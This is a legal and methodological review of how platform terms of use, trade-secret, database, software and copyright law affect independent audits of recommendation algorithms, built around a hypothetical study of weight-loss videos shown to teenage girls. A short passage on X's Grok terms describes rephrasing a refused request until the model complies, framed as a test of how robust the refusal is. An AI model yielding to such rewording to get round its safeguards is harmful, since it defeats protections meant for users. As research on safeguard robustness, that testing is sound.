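# Terms of use and trade-secret law as barriers to independent research on deployed algorithms

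## What outside researchers need and which laws stand in the way

Companies that run search engines, social networks and video services use algorithms to select and order what each user sees. Academics, journalists and campaign groups study those algorithms from outside, often without the company's help and sometimes against its wishes. Contract law and trade-secret law can both hinder this research. Almost every service has terms of use (also called terms of service), a standard contract with its users. These terms often forbid scraping, which means using software to collect data from the pages a service displays instead of through a channel the company provides. Many also forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a product or system functions by observing, testing or taking apart what is available. A company can also claim its algorithm as a trade secret, meaning information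 that has commercial value because it is secret and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation of online intermediaries, gives researchers some rights to data. The effect of those rights depends largely on how they fit with the company's contract. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) found no similar law in force in the United States, where many of the best-known disputes have taken place.

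### Why one screen is not enough

American Airlines' SABRE system is an early example of the kind of bias outsiders look for. Travel agents used SABRE to book flights on many airlines, and employees had noticed that agents tended to pick whichever flight was listed first. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the company then chose display criteria that favoured its own flights. Agents and competitors saw that the top result was often a longer and more expensive American Airlines flight. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told Congress that this preference was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to give their ranking criteria and weights to anyone who asked.

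Travel agents could detect SABRE's bias because they presumably saw much the same list for the same query, but a recommendation feed gives each person a different list. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) describe the result as private "experience cocoons" in which nobody knows what a neighbour's feed contains, whereas everyone could once see the same front page or evening news.

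Suppose a parent sees five dieting videos in a row on a daughter's phone. The daughter may have searched for them or lingered on one last week, the videos may be popular with everybody that day, or the service may recommend them more often to girls her age. The parent cannot tell which from one phone, because there is nothing to compare it with. Sandvig and colleagues likewise argue that a single odd YouTube recommendation can have any number of causes and that only a widespread pattern is a problem. So a researcher needs many observations, from people or accounts that differ in known ways.

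Not every such study tries to discover the formula. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) separates functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, from impact audits, which examine its outputs for bias and other distortions. A regulator will often want an impact audit. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) gives the example of checking whether a platform recommends harmful content to children.

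### Five ways to study a deployed algorithm

Researchers can learn from the code which inputs engineers chose and which rules they wrote, but not what any group of people receives, because the output also depends on personal data and trained models. Few companies publish as much of their code as Reddit, a discussion site that released most of its ranking code. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did, according to Sandvig and colleagues.

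Scraping can record large amounts of what a service displays to any visitor, but it cannot show how the algorithm treats a particular kind of user unless the software logs in as one. Scraped data may also be incomplete. Brown and colleagues point out that someone who scrapes a platform's search results cannot check what the search left out.

In a test-account audit, which most of the literature calls a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the algorithm shows them. The method can isolate a cause, because two accounts can differ in only one respect, but it cannot establish what real people see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok, illustrates both points. The team paired accounts with registered ages of 16–17 and 20–21, gave both the same gender and interest, and ran them side by side for an hour a day over ten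 days in December 2025. Software watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched the account's interest and skipped the rest. After discarding a politics pair whose videos were too hard to classify, the team had six accounts, 7,095 videos and 1,346 advertisements.

They measured profiling by taking the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracting the share on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests. Among commercial posts outside TikTok's paid advertising system, the figures for the 16-year-old "beauty" account were 91.9% and 5.6%, a difference of about 86 percentage points. The differences for the other two minors' accounts were 84 and 93 points. Differences this large in all three accounts are unlikely to be due to chance.

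The comparison between ages is weaker. The adult fitness account received 301 formally paid advertisements and the matching minor account received none, but in the beauty pair the adult account received 6 and the minor account 21. Each condition had only one account, and the significance tests counted advertisements rather than accounts, so nobody can tell how much of such a gap comes from age and how much from one account's history. More accounts would help. So would cloning test accounts from the same initial run so that they start with identical histories, as the TikTok audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) does.

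Results from test accounts also become outdated quickly. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) took about nine person-months to repeat earlier audits. One of those audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but when the team repeated it more than three years later, watch time had the most influence. The team also requested the data TikTok held on the bots used in the study and found signs that the recommender had ignored some of their likes and follows, so the bots may not have tested what the team intended.

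Data donation replaces the bots with real users, who agree to pass on what a service shows them or the data it holds about them. It can show what people actually encounter, but it rarely allows a controlled comparison because donors differ from one another in many ways. Studying children this way also means monitoring them. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of what YouTube recommends to Kyrgyz children, used simulated accounts partly to avoid that.

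Data from the company could in principle cover every user and show what the service recommended to each, but researchers get only what the company chooses or is legally required to release. They usually get it through an API, an interface that lets outside software request data on conditions the company sets. Mosnar and colleagues note that API data can describe the content on a platform but not how the recommender behaves. Brown and colleagues add that several APIs, including some for Google Search and YouTube, return results without personalisation. Companies can also withdraw access. Twitter ended free academic access in 2023, after which comparable access cost roughly $500,000 a year, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for studying public posts, in August 2024.

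### Robin, a tool built around the law

Bodo and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, set out to study how websites treat individual users through a form of data donation. Participants would install a browser plug-in called Robin. When they opened a website on an approved list, Robin sent the traffic through a server that decrypted it, copied it, filtered it and passed it on. The researchers could see what a site learned about a participant, what it displayed, and what the participant did next. They planned to recruit 1,600 people from an established Dutch survey panel and follow them for 24 months, so that the findings would apply to the wider population and survey answers could supplement the browsing data.

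European data protection law obliged the team behind Robin to collect no more data than its purpose required, and most of the design effort went into leaving things out. The approved list had 323 sites in ten categories, including 117 news sites, 32 health sites and only 6 social media sites, and each needed a written justification. Filters removed passwords, bank details and private messages, but any small change to a website could break a filter without warning. Robin could not observe phones or tablets, which the team calls its most important limitation. The need for consent also reduced participation. In a preliminary study half of those asked agreed, and the rate in the live study was slightly lower. People who care most about privacy are probably the most likely to refuse, so even a carefully drawn panel can be skewed.

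The paper gives contract and intellectual property law only a few paragraphs. It says that algorithms could arguably fall under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, and notes that the directive has an exemption for journalists but none for academics. It also says that some sites tolerated research more than others, and that it was uncertain whether and when terms of use bound researchers at all.

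### The legal layers

Several bodies of law can apply to a single study. They protect and bind different people, so a study permitted under one may still violate another.

| Layer | What it protects | Whom it binds | Where a study may touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whatever the company writes into its terms | Those who agreed to the terms | Scraping, false account details, reverse engineering |
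| Trade-secret law | Valuable information that its holder keeps secret | Anyone who obtains, uses or discloses it unlawfully | Learning or publishing the ranking method |
| Copyright and database rights | Creative works; substantial investment in a collection of data | Everyone | Copying videos, or large parts of a site |
| Data protection law | People whom the data can identify | Whoever handles the data, researchers included | Usernames, faces, viewing histories |
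| Computer-misuse law | Computer systems, against unauthorised access | Everyone | Getting past a login or a technical block |

Some of these legal barriers are less restrictive than they look. The database right may not cover a given website, and Bodo and colleagues note that it has a research exception. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to information anyone can read online, but Brown and colleagues describe relaxed rules for research with proper safeguards. They also cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 US ruling in which a federal court held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute.

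Contract is different because the company writes the rule itself. Under the principle of freedom of contract, people may bind themselves to whatever they agree on unless a law prevents it, so a company can forbid what no statute forbids. Anyone may ordinarily note down which videos a website recommends, but if a user has promised not to, the company can sue over the broken promise or close the account. In a 2021 talk, Christian Sandvig, the researcher behind the American case, described a platform whose terms banned recording anything "even with pen and paper". Urman and colleagues, who discuss the talk, could not find the platform.

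The usual justification for terms of use is that a company need not admit anyone to its service, so it may set conditions for entry. According to Sandvig, companies compare scraping to walking into a shop and digging a hole in the floor for science. That comparison assumes damage, and Sandvig replies that an audit barely affects a large platform's servers. The idea of two parties reaching an agreement also doesn't fit very well, since users of a mass service accept the terms or stay away. Freedom of contract has limits too. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and it cannot set aside certain legal rules, called non-waivable rules.

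Companies sometimes ban scraping for reasons other than hostility to research. Urman and colleagues argue that a company loses nothing by imposing a broad ban, while drafting a careful permission takes work and carries risk. In 2021 TikTok's terms did not prohibit scraping for non-commercial purposes; by the end of 2022 they prohibited automated extraction for any purpose. A representative of another large platform said that it had no objection to researchers scraping it but kept the ban to stop commercial rivals. Such a statement does not give researchers a legal defence. A ban can also hinder research without a lawsuit. Sandvig and colleagues reported in 2014 that some scholarly associations held that researchers must not breach terms of use, which could keep results out of certain journals.

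Bodo and colleagues end by asking whether terms of use should be able to make research into algorithms legally impossible, and whether freedom of contract should be limited for the sake of society and of academics whose work advances transparency. They grant that companies invest heavily in their technology and have a fundamental freedom to conduct business. They suggest that governments could clarify and improve the research exceptions in data protection, intellectual property and contract law, but they leave these questions open. They wrote in 2017, before the GDPR applied and before the DSA existed.

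### A study to test the rules on

To illustrate how these rules apply, suppose a team at a university in the EU asks whether a video platform shows more weight-loss content to accounts registered as 16-year-old girls than to accounts registered as 16-year-old boys or 21-year-old women. The European Commission has designated the platform as a very large platform under the DSA because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform's terms forbid automated data collection and false registration details, and the company regards its recommendation system as a trade secret.

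The team has reason to ask. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents, 43% of whom reported receiving unsolicited content that promoted eating disorders as a lifestyle. But the survey relied on patients' memories and had no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether the algorithm shows more of this content to girls of that age. The team considers four study designs.

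- Logged-out scraping. Software collects public videos under weight-loss hashtags, with their view counts, without any account. This would show how much such content exists and how popular it is. It cannot answer the question by itself, because a visitor without an account has no registered age or gender.
- Test accounts. The team registers sixty accounts, twenty in each group, has them all behave identically, and counts the weight-loss videos in each feed. This answers the question most directly, but every account needs an invented person and date of birth.
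- Data donation. Teenagers and young women, with parental consent where the law requires it, pass on their viewing histories or install a plug-in. The team would learn what real girls see, but could not easily tell the algorithm's contribution from the girls' own searches.
- A request for internal data. The team asks the company for figures on how often it recommended weight-loss videos, by registered age and gender. These could settle the matter for all users at once, and the company is the only one that has them.

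## Working out which terms apply to a study

Before a research team can judge whether a ban on scraping is valid, it has to find out what the ban covers and whether anyone on the team agreed to it. Platforms' contracts are long, differ by region and change often, so the team can easily read the wrong version.

### Finding the right text

X, formerly Twitter, has one set of terms for Europe and another for the rest of the world. X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) reproduces both as they stood from 15 November 2024. Users in the EU contract with an Irish company, Twitter International Unlimited Company, while users in the United States contract with X Corp. and accept Texas law. The latest revision took effect on 9 October 2026 and, according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), clarifies that the European version's choice of Irish law leaves in place any protection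 that users cannot waive under their own country's law.

Both versions of X's terms incorporate other documents, including its rules and policies, so a researcher has to read those too. Meta's *Terms of Service* cover Facebook and Messenger, but Instagram has its own terms, and anyone who collects data automatically must also follow the Automated Data Collection Terms. One version of the *Terms of Service* names Meta Platforms, Inc., the American company, as the contracting party, so a European team would need to check each clause against the version for Europe.

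A platform's terms can change during a long study. X revised its terms in November 2024, January 2026 and October 2026, and it treats continued use after the effective date as agreement. Meta promises at least 30 days' notice of most changes. A ten-day run of test accounts will probably fall under one version, but a two-year panel like the one planned for Robin could fall under several. It makes sense to save a dated copy of the terms when each account opens and another whenever the company announces a change.

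### The clauses that matter

Bans on automated access apply to almost every study. X forbids crawling or scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its prior written consent. Fortune (2023) reported that X introduced this wording in September 2023. The January 2026 revision kept it, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, and X's summary of the October 2026 changes doesn't mention it. Meta forbids collecting data by "automated means" without permission. Its terms are dated 1 January 2025, according to *Automated Data Collection Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. TikTok's terms from late 2022, as quoted by Urman and colleagues, banned extracting "any data or content from the Platform using any automated system or software".

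A person who watches a feed and takes notes by hand isn't using an automated system. But watching sixty accounts for an hour a day over ten days would take 600 hours, and people are unlikely to behave as uniformly as software does.

Bans on reverse engineering can be narrower than they first appear. X's 2024 terms ban reverse engineering the software that X provides to users, except where the law expressly permits it. That describes taking the app apart, and a researcher can count the posts the app displays without doing so. Meta requires written permission to reverse engineer its "products or their components", again subject to legal exceptions, and a ranking system is more plausibly a component of a product than software provided to users. Whether Meta's ban applies may then depend on the aim of the audit. A functionality audit, which tries to infer the ranking method, fits the ordinary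 meaning of reverse engineering much better than an impact audit that only counts weight-loss videos.

Companies that offer AI assistants use similar clauses. Perplexity AI's customer terms ban attempts to reverse engineer its service, according to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use*, an archive entry from May 2026. CryptoSlate reports that X, whose assistant is called Grok, went further in January 2026 and banned bypassing the platform's controls, including through "jailbreaking" (wording a request to defeat a model's safeguards) and "prompt engineering".

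A researcher who asks Grok for a diet plan in the words of a 16-year-old bypasses nothing. If Grok refuses and the researcher rephrases the request until it complies, the clause probably applies, even though rephrasing is an obvious way to test how robust the refusal is. The line between these two kinds of test is hard to draw because every test prompt is engineered to some degree.

Creating a false account is a separate breach. Facebook users must give the name they use in everyday life, provide accurate information about themselves, and keep a single account for personal purposes. A test account in the name of an invented teenager breaks all these rules.

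In the United States, giving false details can also create a legal risk separate from the terms. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, describe planning a study of online age checks in which a participant would wear simple disguises and present various identity cards. They designed the study to avoid unauthorised access to any system, but found that anti-fraud laws were the harder problem. Entering an invented birthday is a milder deception than presenting a false identity card, but researchers with test accounts may have to do both if a platform begins to demand proof of age.

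Clauses on credentials and data mostly affect data donation and purchased datasets. Meta's users may not share their password, let anyone else into their account, or collect other users' passwords. A donor who downloads their own data and gives researchers the file breaks none of these rules. Meta also bans buying or selling data obtained from its services, whether or not it was collected through a login, except where its rules for developers allow it. An account holder who buys a dataset from a scraping company therefore breaches Meta's terms, even if they scraped nothing themselves.

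### When a visitor becomes a party

Someone who opens an account usually clicks a button to accept the terms, and that click is good evidence of agreement. Companies also try to bind people who click nothing. Under X's 2024 terms, using the service "constitutes acceptance", and Meta tells anyone who disagrees with its terms not to access Facebook. On that view, reading one public post creates a contract. In Verfassungsblog's *A2D for Researchers in Digital Platforms* (2024), the legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren objects that standard terms which apply to every visitor in effect give a company a right against everyone, not just those who agreed.

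The best-known case on logged-out scraping is a dispute between Meta and Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping tools and datasets to customers including academic institutions. Bright Data held Facebook and Instagram accounts between April 2021 and December 2022. It conceded that the terms applied to it then but said it used the accounts only for advertising. In November 2022 Meta gave it 48 hours to stop scraping and selling user data. Bright Data replied that it had closed its accounts and rejected the terms, and continued to collect what people without an account could see. Meta sued in January 2023 for breach of contract, among other claims.

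The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bright Data on the contract claims in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). It found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped non-public data while logged in. Zyte, itself a scraping business, reports that the court read Meta's terms as applying only to someone who was logged in and using the account to scrape. If so, the ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, which Meta could change.

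Meta's current terms ban automated collection "regardless of whether" the person is logged in to a Facebook account. Facebook's *Automated Data Collection* (2025), a guide for developers, adds that the rule applies even to unintentional or unsuccessful conduct. So a researcher who has a personal Facebook account under these terms has promised not to scrape Facebook even while logged out, and can't rely on the 2024 ruling. A colleague who has never had an account is in a better position, because the new wording doesn't make them a party to the contract.

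Closing an account before collecting data may not free a researcher from the platform's terms. Under X's 2024 terms, the misuse rules, including the scraping ban, continue to apply after the agreement ends. Bright Data disputed that Meta's terms could apply after it had left, but its victory is weak support for researchers whose former contracts expressly keep such restrictions in force.

In Europe, national law largely decides when a contract is formed, so there is no single test for whether browsing a site binds a visitor to its terms. Agreement is easier to establish when the user clicks to accept. In *El Majdoub* (2015), a case about a car sold online, the EU's Court of Justice held that clicking to accept a seller's terms could meet the formal requirements for a clause on which court hears disputes, provided the buyer could save and print the text before the sale. Some national courts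 have not required a click. In *Ryanair v. Billigfluege.de* (2010), the Irish High Court held that a company that used the airline's website to obtain fares was bound by a similar clause in the site's terms, which visitors could read through a link on the page.

Both cases involved businesses and a preliminary question about the right court, so they are weak guides to whether a student who reads public posts has promised not to record them. A court would probably consider how visible the terms were and whether the visitor knew of them. Meta argued that Bright Data had used its services with actual knowledge of the terms, and a team that has quoted the terms in its ethics application could hardly deny knowing about them. Knowing about terms is different from accepting them, but the team should treat the question of acceptance as unsettled.

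### Whom the contract binds

University staff may accept terms as individuals, but platforms also let people accept on behalf of an organisation. X's terms and the Meta Platform Terms, which govern developers, both require anyone who does so to guarantee that they have authority to bind the organisation. Doctoral students rarely have that authority. If a student without it accepts in the university's name, the guarantee is false, and whether the university owes the company anything will depend on national rules about who may act for an institution. Registering as a private person avoids that problem but makes the student solely responsible to the company under the contract.

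Asking the university first often doesn't settle the matter. In the experience of Urman et al. and their peers, legal departments typically say researchers may not collect the data, while ethics boards say the question is outside their remit. Researchers then often go ahead without formal approval, pointing out that others collect such data all the time. If a company objects, senior academics can usually count on the university's lawyers, but early-career researchers often can't, and some of them need their next contract to keep a residence permit.

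A researcher who hires a contractor to do the work still bears some of the responsibility. X's 2024 terms make it a breach to "facilitate or assist others" in breaking them, and Meta's users likewise agree not to support others in prohibited conduct. X's January 2026 revision narrowed the related wording in its damages clause to a user who "induces or knowingly facilitates" a violation. That change may protect a programmer who publishes a general-purpose tool, but it does not protect an account holder who commissions a scrape of X.

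A volunteer who donates data has a separate contract with the platform. If a plug-in automatically copies videos from the volunteer's feed, the volunteer is arguably collecting data by automated means, and the researcher who supplied the plug-in is arguably helping. Meta can suspend an account for that, so a consent form should mention this risk. Volunteers mostly avoid the problem if they download a file that the platform provides and pass it on. National law again determines whether a 16-year-old's acceptance of the terms is binding. X's terms allow an authorised adult to accept for a minor.

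### Separate contracts for research APIs

A researcher who wants data through an API normally has to accept a second agreement. Under its own terms, the X Developer Agreement takes effect when a developer clicks to accept it or uses the material. These agreements can regulate what the researcher does with the data after collecting it, including what they may publish.

TikTok's terms for its Research API required academics to give advance notice of forthcoming research, submit it for review before publication and delete certain data after use, as Verfassungsblog reported in February 2024. Even without a veto, a company that sees a critical paper early has time to prepare a reply or raise objections that delay publication. Meta exerts control at an earlier stage, by allowing researchers to use its Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts, only for an "Approved Purpose" that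 Meta authorises at its sole discretion.

X's *Developer Policy* restricts publication most directly. Without X's written permission, nobody may use its API or content to publish findings that "measure, analyze, or attempt to identify" behaviour or content that breaks X's policies. This covers much of what a researcher on hate speech or self-harm would want to study. The policy also bans using the API to measure X's performance, functionality or usage for benchmarking, competitive or commercial purposes. Users must keep to the project they described when they applied, so a researcher who notices something unexpected in the data may need new approval before looking into it.

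Deletion duties can distort a study's results even when the company never objects to the study. X requires anyone who stores its posts to delete whatever X or the author has since removed, as soon as reasonably possible or within 24 hours of a request. This protects people who regret a post. But if a team collected weight-loss posts under such a rule and the platform later removed the most dangerous ones, the team would have to delete the records it most needed, and a count of the rest would understate what users saw. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about harmful content in general in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They also report that X told some researchers to delete all their existing data or pay $42,000 a month.

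Limits on sharing data make it harder for others to check a result. Under X's *Developer Policy*, someone who provides X data to third parties may usually pass on only post and user IDs, and no more than 1.5 million post IDs to one organisation in 30 days. The recipient must then fetch the posts again and cannot recover any that have since disappeared. X's documents differ on the rules for academics. *Restricted use cases* lets them share unlimited IDs for non-commercial research, whereas the *Developer Policy* requires X's written approval and allows only as many IDs as the research needs. A team that relies on the more permissive terms should get X to confirm them in writing. The policy exempts researchers who obtain API access through Article 40 of the DSA from these sharing limits and refers them instead to the DSA's procedures and the Developer Agreement.

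Accepting an API agreement often means giving up the freedom to scrape, as a matter of contract. According to Facebook's guide, developers who create an integration have agreed to the ordinary terms, including the scraping ban, and may collect data by software only through the APIs unless they have written permission. X's developers must comply with all of X's policies. A researcher who could once have argued that they never accepted any terms loses that argument by signing up. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who use both APIs and scraping may also hesitate to publish scraped findings for fear of losing API access. That matters because scraped data offer one way to check whether the API returns everything it should.

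A research group could separate the two kinds of work, so that the people who scrape have not signed any agreement. This is cumbersome in a small team, and it fails if someone with authority has accepted the agreement for the whole university.

### When staff welcome what the terms forbid

A company's written terms can be stricter than its actual attitude. Besides the platform representative who privately had no objection to scraping, Urman and colleagues describe two requests for permission. In the first, the owners of a website whose terms prohibited scraping agreed, and were surprised to be asked because they assumed that public data needed no permission. In the second, a large platform allowed automated collection and at first agreed to confirm this for a journal, but its legal department then advised against issuing any confirmation.

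These are a few anecdotes about unnamed companies, so they can't show how common such tolerance is. Companies that dislike an audit may also be less likely to answer a friendly email. Still, the lawyers' advice in the second case fits the paper's claim that companies write broad bans out of caution.

A researcher should ask anyway, and keep the reply. An informal yes may help the researcher if the company later complains, depending on who gave it and how national law treats such assurances. It may not satisfy a clause like X's, which requires prior written consent. An employee's email is in writing, but the employee may have no authority to waive the company's terms.

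### Applying the clauses to the four designs

The video platform in the weight-loss study bans automated collection and false details. The table assumes that its terms also include the other common clauses, which limit each person to one account and forbid sharing passwords, reverse engineering and helping others to breach the terms. The table covers only what the wording forbids, whether or not a court would enforce it.

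| Design | Who has a contract with the platform | Clauses the design would breach | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out scraping | Any team member with an account; other visitors only if browsing counts as acceptance | Automated access, for those who have a contract | A ban that reaches only logged-in use, as the court reportedly read Meta's earlier terms |
| Test accounts | Whoever registers the sixty accounts, and perhaps the university | False details; one account per person; automated access | Watching by hand removes only the automated-access breach; trying to infer the ranking method may add reverse engineering |
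| Data donation by exported file | Each volunteer | None of these, if volunteers download and send their own files | Asking volunteers for passwords would breach the credentials clause |
| Data donation by plug-in | Each volunteer, and any researcher with an account | Automated access by the volunteer; helping others to breach by the researcher | Written permission from the platform, or volunteers who take notes by hand |
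| Request for internal data | The requesting researcher or university, once it signs an access agreement | None, because asking breaches no clause | The access agreement may add duties on purpose, deletion, sharing and review before publication |

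## Judging whether a contractual ban is enforceable in Europe

The EU has no general law of contract, so national law settles most disputes about whether a ban on scraping or reverse engineering is valid. EU legislation adds some rules that parties cannot waive by contract. One of these, Article 40(12) of the DSA, gives some researchers access to public data. Legislators wrote the others for databases, software, copyright and consumers, and they fit research on algorithms unevenly.

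### Ryanair v PR Aviation

The leading European case on scraping bans is *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). PR Aviation ran a website where people could compare low-cost flights and book them for a commission. When someone searched, its software fetched data from a dataset linked to Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box to accept its terms, which banned using software to extract data for commercial purposes without a written licence. Ryanair sued in the Netherlands for infringement of its rights in the data and for breach of the terms.

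The EU's 1996 Database Directive protects databases in two ways. Copyright covers a database whose selection or arrangement is its author's own intellectual creation. A separate database right covers one whose maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2012 that Ryanair had not shown such an investment, and the Dutch Supreme Court considered that the data also lacked the originality copyright requires.

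Only the contract was still at issue. The directive gives lawful users of a database some rights, and Article 15 voids any contract term that takes them away. The Dutch Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether users also have these rights when neither copyright nor the database right protects the database.

The CJEU held that the Database Directive's user rights apply only where the database owner holds the exclusive right that each one limits. The right to make normal use of a database is in the directive's chapter on copyright and limits copyright, while the right to take small parts of it is in the chapter on the database right and limits that right. The Dutch courts had found that Ryanair held neither exclusive right, so the directive did not stop it from restricting the use of its data by contract.

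The CJEU left the validity of Ryanair's ban to national law. PR Aviation had ticked a box accepting Ryanair's terms, but not every user of the data will have done so. According to Elvinger Hoss, a Luxembourg law firm, a company suing over such a ban must prove that the defendant knew and accepted the terms. Someone who took the same fares from PR Aviation's comparison site would not have been bound by Ryanair's terms.

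### Why an unprotected database can be harder to use

Suppose a researcher has accepted a video site's terms, which ban scraping. The site holds a million public videos and has spent enough on checking and presenting its collection to hold the database right. Article 8 of the Database Directive then allows a lawful user to extract insubstantial parts "for any purposes whatsoever", and Article 15 voids any term to the contrary. The researcher can probably record the titles of 300 videos despite the ban.

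The second site has invested too little to qualify for the database right. The researcher therefore can't infringe that right, but also lacks the rights that users of a protected database have, so the site can enforce the promise not to record those 300 titles. Law Gazette called the result "rather surprising and counterintuitive", since an owner with no intellectual property may have broader rights than one with it. PR Aviation had objected that owners would then have less reason to want protection. The CJEU replied that the exclusive rights arise automatically and need no prior contract, which makes them useful against people who haven't agreed to any terms.

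In practice, the first site's database right helps the researcher less than the example suggests. Article 8 covers only insubstantial parts, and Article 7(5) prohibits taking such parts repeatedly and systematically if this conflicts with normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms its maker's interests. A scraper that runs daily for months certainly takes data repeatedly and systematically, but the harm would be hard to show because an academic study rarely competes with the platform.

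It is also unclear who counts as a lawful user. The CJEU described lawful users as third parties whom the database's creator has authorised to use it. A company could argue that its terms authorise people to watch videos but not to collect them with software, and that anyone running a scraper therefore has no user rights. Accepting that argument would let companies use a contract to remove rights that Article 15 protects against contracts, so a court might well reject it.

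A researcher who relies on Article 8 has to argue that the platform holds a database right, and a court that agrees might find that the researcher infringed it. According to BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*, a Danish court found in October 2025 that the rental site BoligPortal had made a substantial investment, even though landlords write the listings. The company had checked listings against public registers, telephoned landlords, and spent heavily on its platform. ReData, a property data company, had copied eight data points from the site, such as rent and number of rooms. The court couldn't tell what share of the database this was, but it treated the data as substantial because of the investment they represented. A video platform that moderates uploads and organises them into searchable pages could argue along the same lines.

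### Testing an app and testing a server

The EU's Software Directive (2009/24) deals more directly with reverse engineering. Under Article 5(3), anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works to identify the ideas behind it. They may do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program in ways they are entitled to. Article 8 voids contract terms that take this right away.

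The CJEU interpreted an earlier version of the rule in *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012). SAS Institute sold statistical software for which customers wrote their own scripts, and World Programming wanted to sell a rival product that could run those scripts. It bought copies of SAS's "Learning Edition", whose licence allowed only non-production use, studied how they behaved, and imitated that behaviour without seeing the source code. The CJEU held that copyright protects a program's expression, such as its code, but not what the program does. It also held that a buyer may study a program through acts the licence permits, even for a purpose outside the licence, as long as the buyer doesn't infringe the copyright.

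This lets researchers who have a platform's app on their own phone run it, watch what it displays and vary the input to see what changes, even if the terms ban reverse engineering. But Article 6 allows decompilation (translating a program back into readable code) only where it is indispensable for making another program work with the original, and it forbids using the information for anything else. A team that wants to find out how the app reports watch time therefore cannot rely on Article 6.

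The directive helps much less with a recommendation algorithm, because the algorithm runs on the company's servers and the researcher has neither a copy nor a licence to run one. Article 5(3) refers to a person entitled to use a copy, and World Programming had bought its copies. One could argue that a user who swipes to the next video is running the ranking program remotely, but a court would have to extend the rule a long way to cover that user.

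Copyright doesn't prevent this research, since it doesn't protect the ideas behind an algorithm and a researcher who infers a ranking rule from a feed copies no code. The contractual ban still applies, because Article 8 protects only the rights listed in the directive. As in *Ryanair*, the researcher has no user right to invoke against the ban, because user rights limit exclusive rights and the company has none over this activity.

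A browser plug-in that rewrites a page's code may also raise a copyright problem. In a 2025 case about an ad blocker (*I ZR 131/23*), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) overturned part of a Hamburg judgment and reopened the claim that the ad blocker unlawfully altered a computer program. A data-donation plug-in that only reads the page is less exposed to that claim.

### The exception for text and data mining

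The Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (European Parliament and Council, 2019), gives university researchers in Europe their best general argument against a scraping ban. It defines text and data mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Using software to count weight-loss videos fits that definition. Article 3 allows research organisations to copy works and extract data from databases for this purpose, if they have "lawful access" to the material. Article 7(1) makes any contractual provision contrary to that exception unenforceable.

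A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose primary goal is research, or education that includes research. It must be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by the state. A company with decisive influence over it may not get preferential access to the results. Newspapers and most campaign groups don't meet this definition.

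#### What counts as lawful access

A logged-in Facebook user may read posts but may not collect them by software, and it is disputed whether that user has lawful access for mining. *Kratzen und Schürfen im Datenmilieu* (Golla and v. Schönfeld, 2019) examined this under an earlier German version of the exception. It concluded that permission to see the content is enough, because otherwise a company that cannot ban mining could get the same result by banning automated access. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* likewise takes the view that the lawful-access condition does not let rightholders exclude mining by contract.

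Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, is more sceptical. He doubts that a researcher who exceeds a contract's limits on access still has lawful access, provided that copyright law respects freedom of contract. A company can set such limits without mentioning mining, by requiring individual logins, restricting access to one country or showing material only in a browser, so a court would have no ban on mining to disregard.

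Szkalej's argument is strongest for subscriptions and accounts, where the company grants access on conditions. It is weaker for public pages because, under recital 14 of the directive, lawful access should also cover content "freely available online". A logged-out researcher is therefore in a better position than a logged-in one, even though the logged-in researcher has the company's permission.

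#### What the exception leaves in place

Article 3 removes liability for copying works and extracting data, and Article 7(1) makes contract terms that contradict it unenforceable. Neither article releases researchers from every promise they made to the platform. If a team registers an account for an invented 16-year-old, giving a false birthday isn't copying, and a ban on false details doesn't contradict the right to mine data. The same goes for rules against sharing passwords or opening several accounts. A court could therefore allow the team to analyse the videos and still find that it breached the contract when it opened the accounts.

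The exception may be more useful against a contractual duty to delete data. Article 3(2) lets researchers keep their copies for scientific purposes, including to verify results, if they store them securely. If a platform's contract required deletion as soon as a project ended, a team that had made its copies under Article 3 could argue that the clause was unenforceable. By contrast, under older German law, Universität Hamburg (2020) told its researchers that they had to delete scraped data after the project, except for copies passed to archives and libraries, and that rightholders could claim payment.

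Enforceability is harder to judge when researchers collect only facts. Copyright doesn't protect a view count, an upload date or a video's position in a list, although the database right may protect a large collection of them. If the company has no database right and the researchers record only view counts, there is no exclusive right for Article 3 to limit, so the company can argue that its ban does not contradict Article 3.

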